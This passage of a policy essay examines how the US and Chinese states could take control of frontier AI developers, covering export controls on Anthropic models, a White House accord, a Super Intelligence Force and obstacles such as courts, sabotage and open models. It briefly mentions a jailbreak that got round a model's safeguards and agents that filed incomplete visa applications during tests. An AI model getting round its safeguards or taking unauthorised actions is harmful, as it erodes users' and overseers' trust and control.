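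Anthropic understood the reason to be that someone had shown the government a "jailbreak", a way of getting round the model's safeguards. The company said the demonstration had found only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. The letter gave no details, so we have only Anthropic's description of the evidence.

The Commerce Department first let trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again, then lifted the export controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. Gokkoyun (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said his staff had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. No American law requires developers to get approval for a model, so officials had in effect created a licensing requirement by using export controls, which were meant for something else.

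For 18 days, the state made two of the six decisions: who could use two of the world's strongest models, and when they would return. Anthropic still chose what to train. Lutnick's department is not part of the armed forces or the Pentagon, but he spoke of alignment "across the US Government", so defence officials may have been involved. Nobody has shown that they made either decision.

The directive may have had effects beyond what it ordered. Two weeks later, OpenAI made its voluntary arrangement with the government over GPT-5.6 Sol. A company that has just seen a rival lose its best product in one evening has a strong reason to volunteer. We can't tell how much this influenced OpenAI, but it shows how soft nationalisation can work without a second order.

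### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In late September Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it commits the companies to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and Trump cannot enforce it in court, though he calls it "morally binding". It gives the defence establishment no decision-making power.

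On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's approach to AI. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, whose office oversees all American intelligence agencies, including the NSA, but isn't part of the Pentagon. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the group adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology. Its recommendations are due around 12 February 2027, or on 1 February if the 120 days run from the group's creation.

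Emil Michael, one of Clayton's deputies on the Force, is the defence undersecretary who negotiated with Amodei and then wrote the memorandum that justified the supply-chain label. He is to build a system through which AI companies report hacks, jailbreaks and other accidents. The Force's first case concerned Anthropic agents that had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests. Clayton told an interviewer that the government should be "the cop on the beat", and MeriTalk reports that the Force is considering making incident reports compulsory.

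So a defence official will probably be among the first people outside a company to hear when its models misbehave. That information is useful to anyone who later wants more control, but the Force's first meeting didn't discuss any new laws or rules.

Small measures can still add up to state control. Suppose that in February the Force recommends compulsory approval before each large training run, military-grade security at the developers' data centres, and a government veto on releases. Each has ordinary precedents in other industries. Together they would give officials the final say on at least three of the six decisions, and the state would have crossed the line without buying or seizing anything. The claim about militaries would then depend heavily on whether the officials worked for Michael, Clayton or Lutnick.

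### What could stop a takeover

Researchers can resign or protest. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google let the contract expire. In March 2026 employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic, a competitor. The June directive barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the company's own best models, and a takeover that permanently excluded foreigners would also lose many of the people who make the company valuable.

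But someone who resigns from the leading developer needs somewhere else to work, and only a few organisations have enough chips for frontier research. In a takeover, the state might control several of them. A frightening enough rival can also persuade researchers to stay, as fear of a German bomb helped to keep civilian scientists at Los Alamos.

Government appears slow to buy technology, since ChatGPT Mil arrived 203 days after it was announced, but it can forbid things very quickly. Fable 5, for example, was available in the afternoon of 12 June and gone that night. A state could therefore stop a company at the critical moment much more easily than it could run the company's research afterwards. In a race, stopping its own leading developer would help a state only if it could restart the work before a rival caught up.

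Courts can protect a company, but not reliably. The California court ruled for Anthropic six months after Trump's order. With rivals two months behind, a company could lose its lead in a third of that time. In April, the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend the label, and said that it would not lightly manage how the Pentagon gets AI technology "during an active military conflict". The war with Iran had begun within days of the dispute. Judges sometimes resist a president in wartime, as they did when Truman seized the steel mills, but a company shouldn't count on it, particularly if officials say that the technology itself could decide the war.

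Rival states might sabotage a government project, according to *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect that a state trying to build superintelligence alone would frighten its rivals into stopping it, first by spying and cyberattacks on its training runs, and in the extreme case by bombing its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They conclude that an American Manhattan Project for AI would be a mistake, because China would notice the huge data centres and might attack before the project succeeded.

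The threat of sabotage is a limited obstacle to a state takeover, because China would have nearly the same reason to attack a private American company if it feared the company was about to build superintelligence. A state could probably protect a data centre better than a company could, so a serious campaign of sabotage might lead to a takeover. The argument also depends on each side being able to tell how close the other is to superintelligence. Without that knowledge, a rival might act too late to deter anything, or panic and start a war over an ordinary commercial model.

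Even a successful takeover might not give a state control for long, because other developers release models that anyone can download. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best of these were about three months behind the best closed models on average. The US government couldn't recall a Chinese model that people had already copied around the world. This is a strong reason to doubt that one state could keep strong AI to itself, but not that a state could get it first. If AI really did speed up progress a hundredfold, three months might be all the state needed.

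### Would it be easier in China?

The Chinese state needs no new powers to control its AI companies. Since August 2023 companies have had to satisfy the internet regulator before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, so officials already decide which chatbots are released. State bodies own 1% of important subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba, and the ByteDance stake comes with a seat on the subsidiary's board. In 2020 regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's stock market listing two days before trading was due to start. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers and founders to avoid visiting the United States.

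Of the same six decisions, Chinese officials already heavily influence when a model is released, what it may say and who may work on it. A Chinese equivalent of Anthropic could object to the army's terms in private, but it is hard to imagine the company winning a court judgment against the defence minister for retaliation.

Most of these powers belong to civilian regulators and the Communist Party, so they don't give the PLA control of Chinese AI today. But Xi Jinping leads both the party and the commission that commands the PLA, and he could put an AI company under PLA control without asking a court or legislature. Chinese AI companies have far fewer advanced chips than American ones. If an American company built strong AI first, taking over a Chinese company would give the PLA firm control only of the second system.
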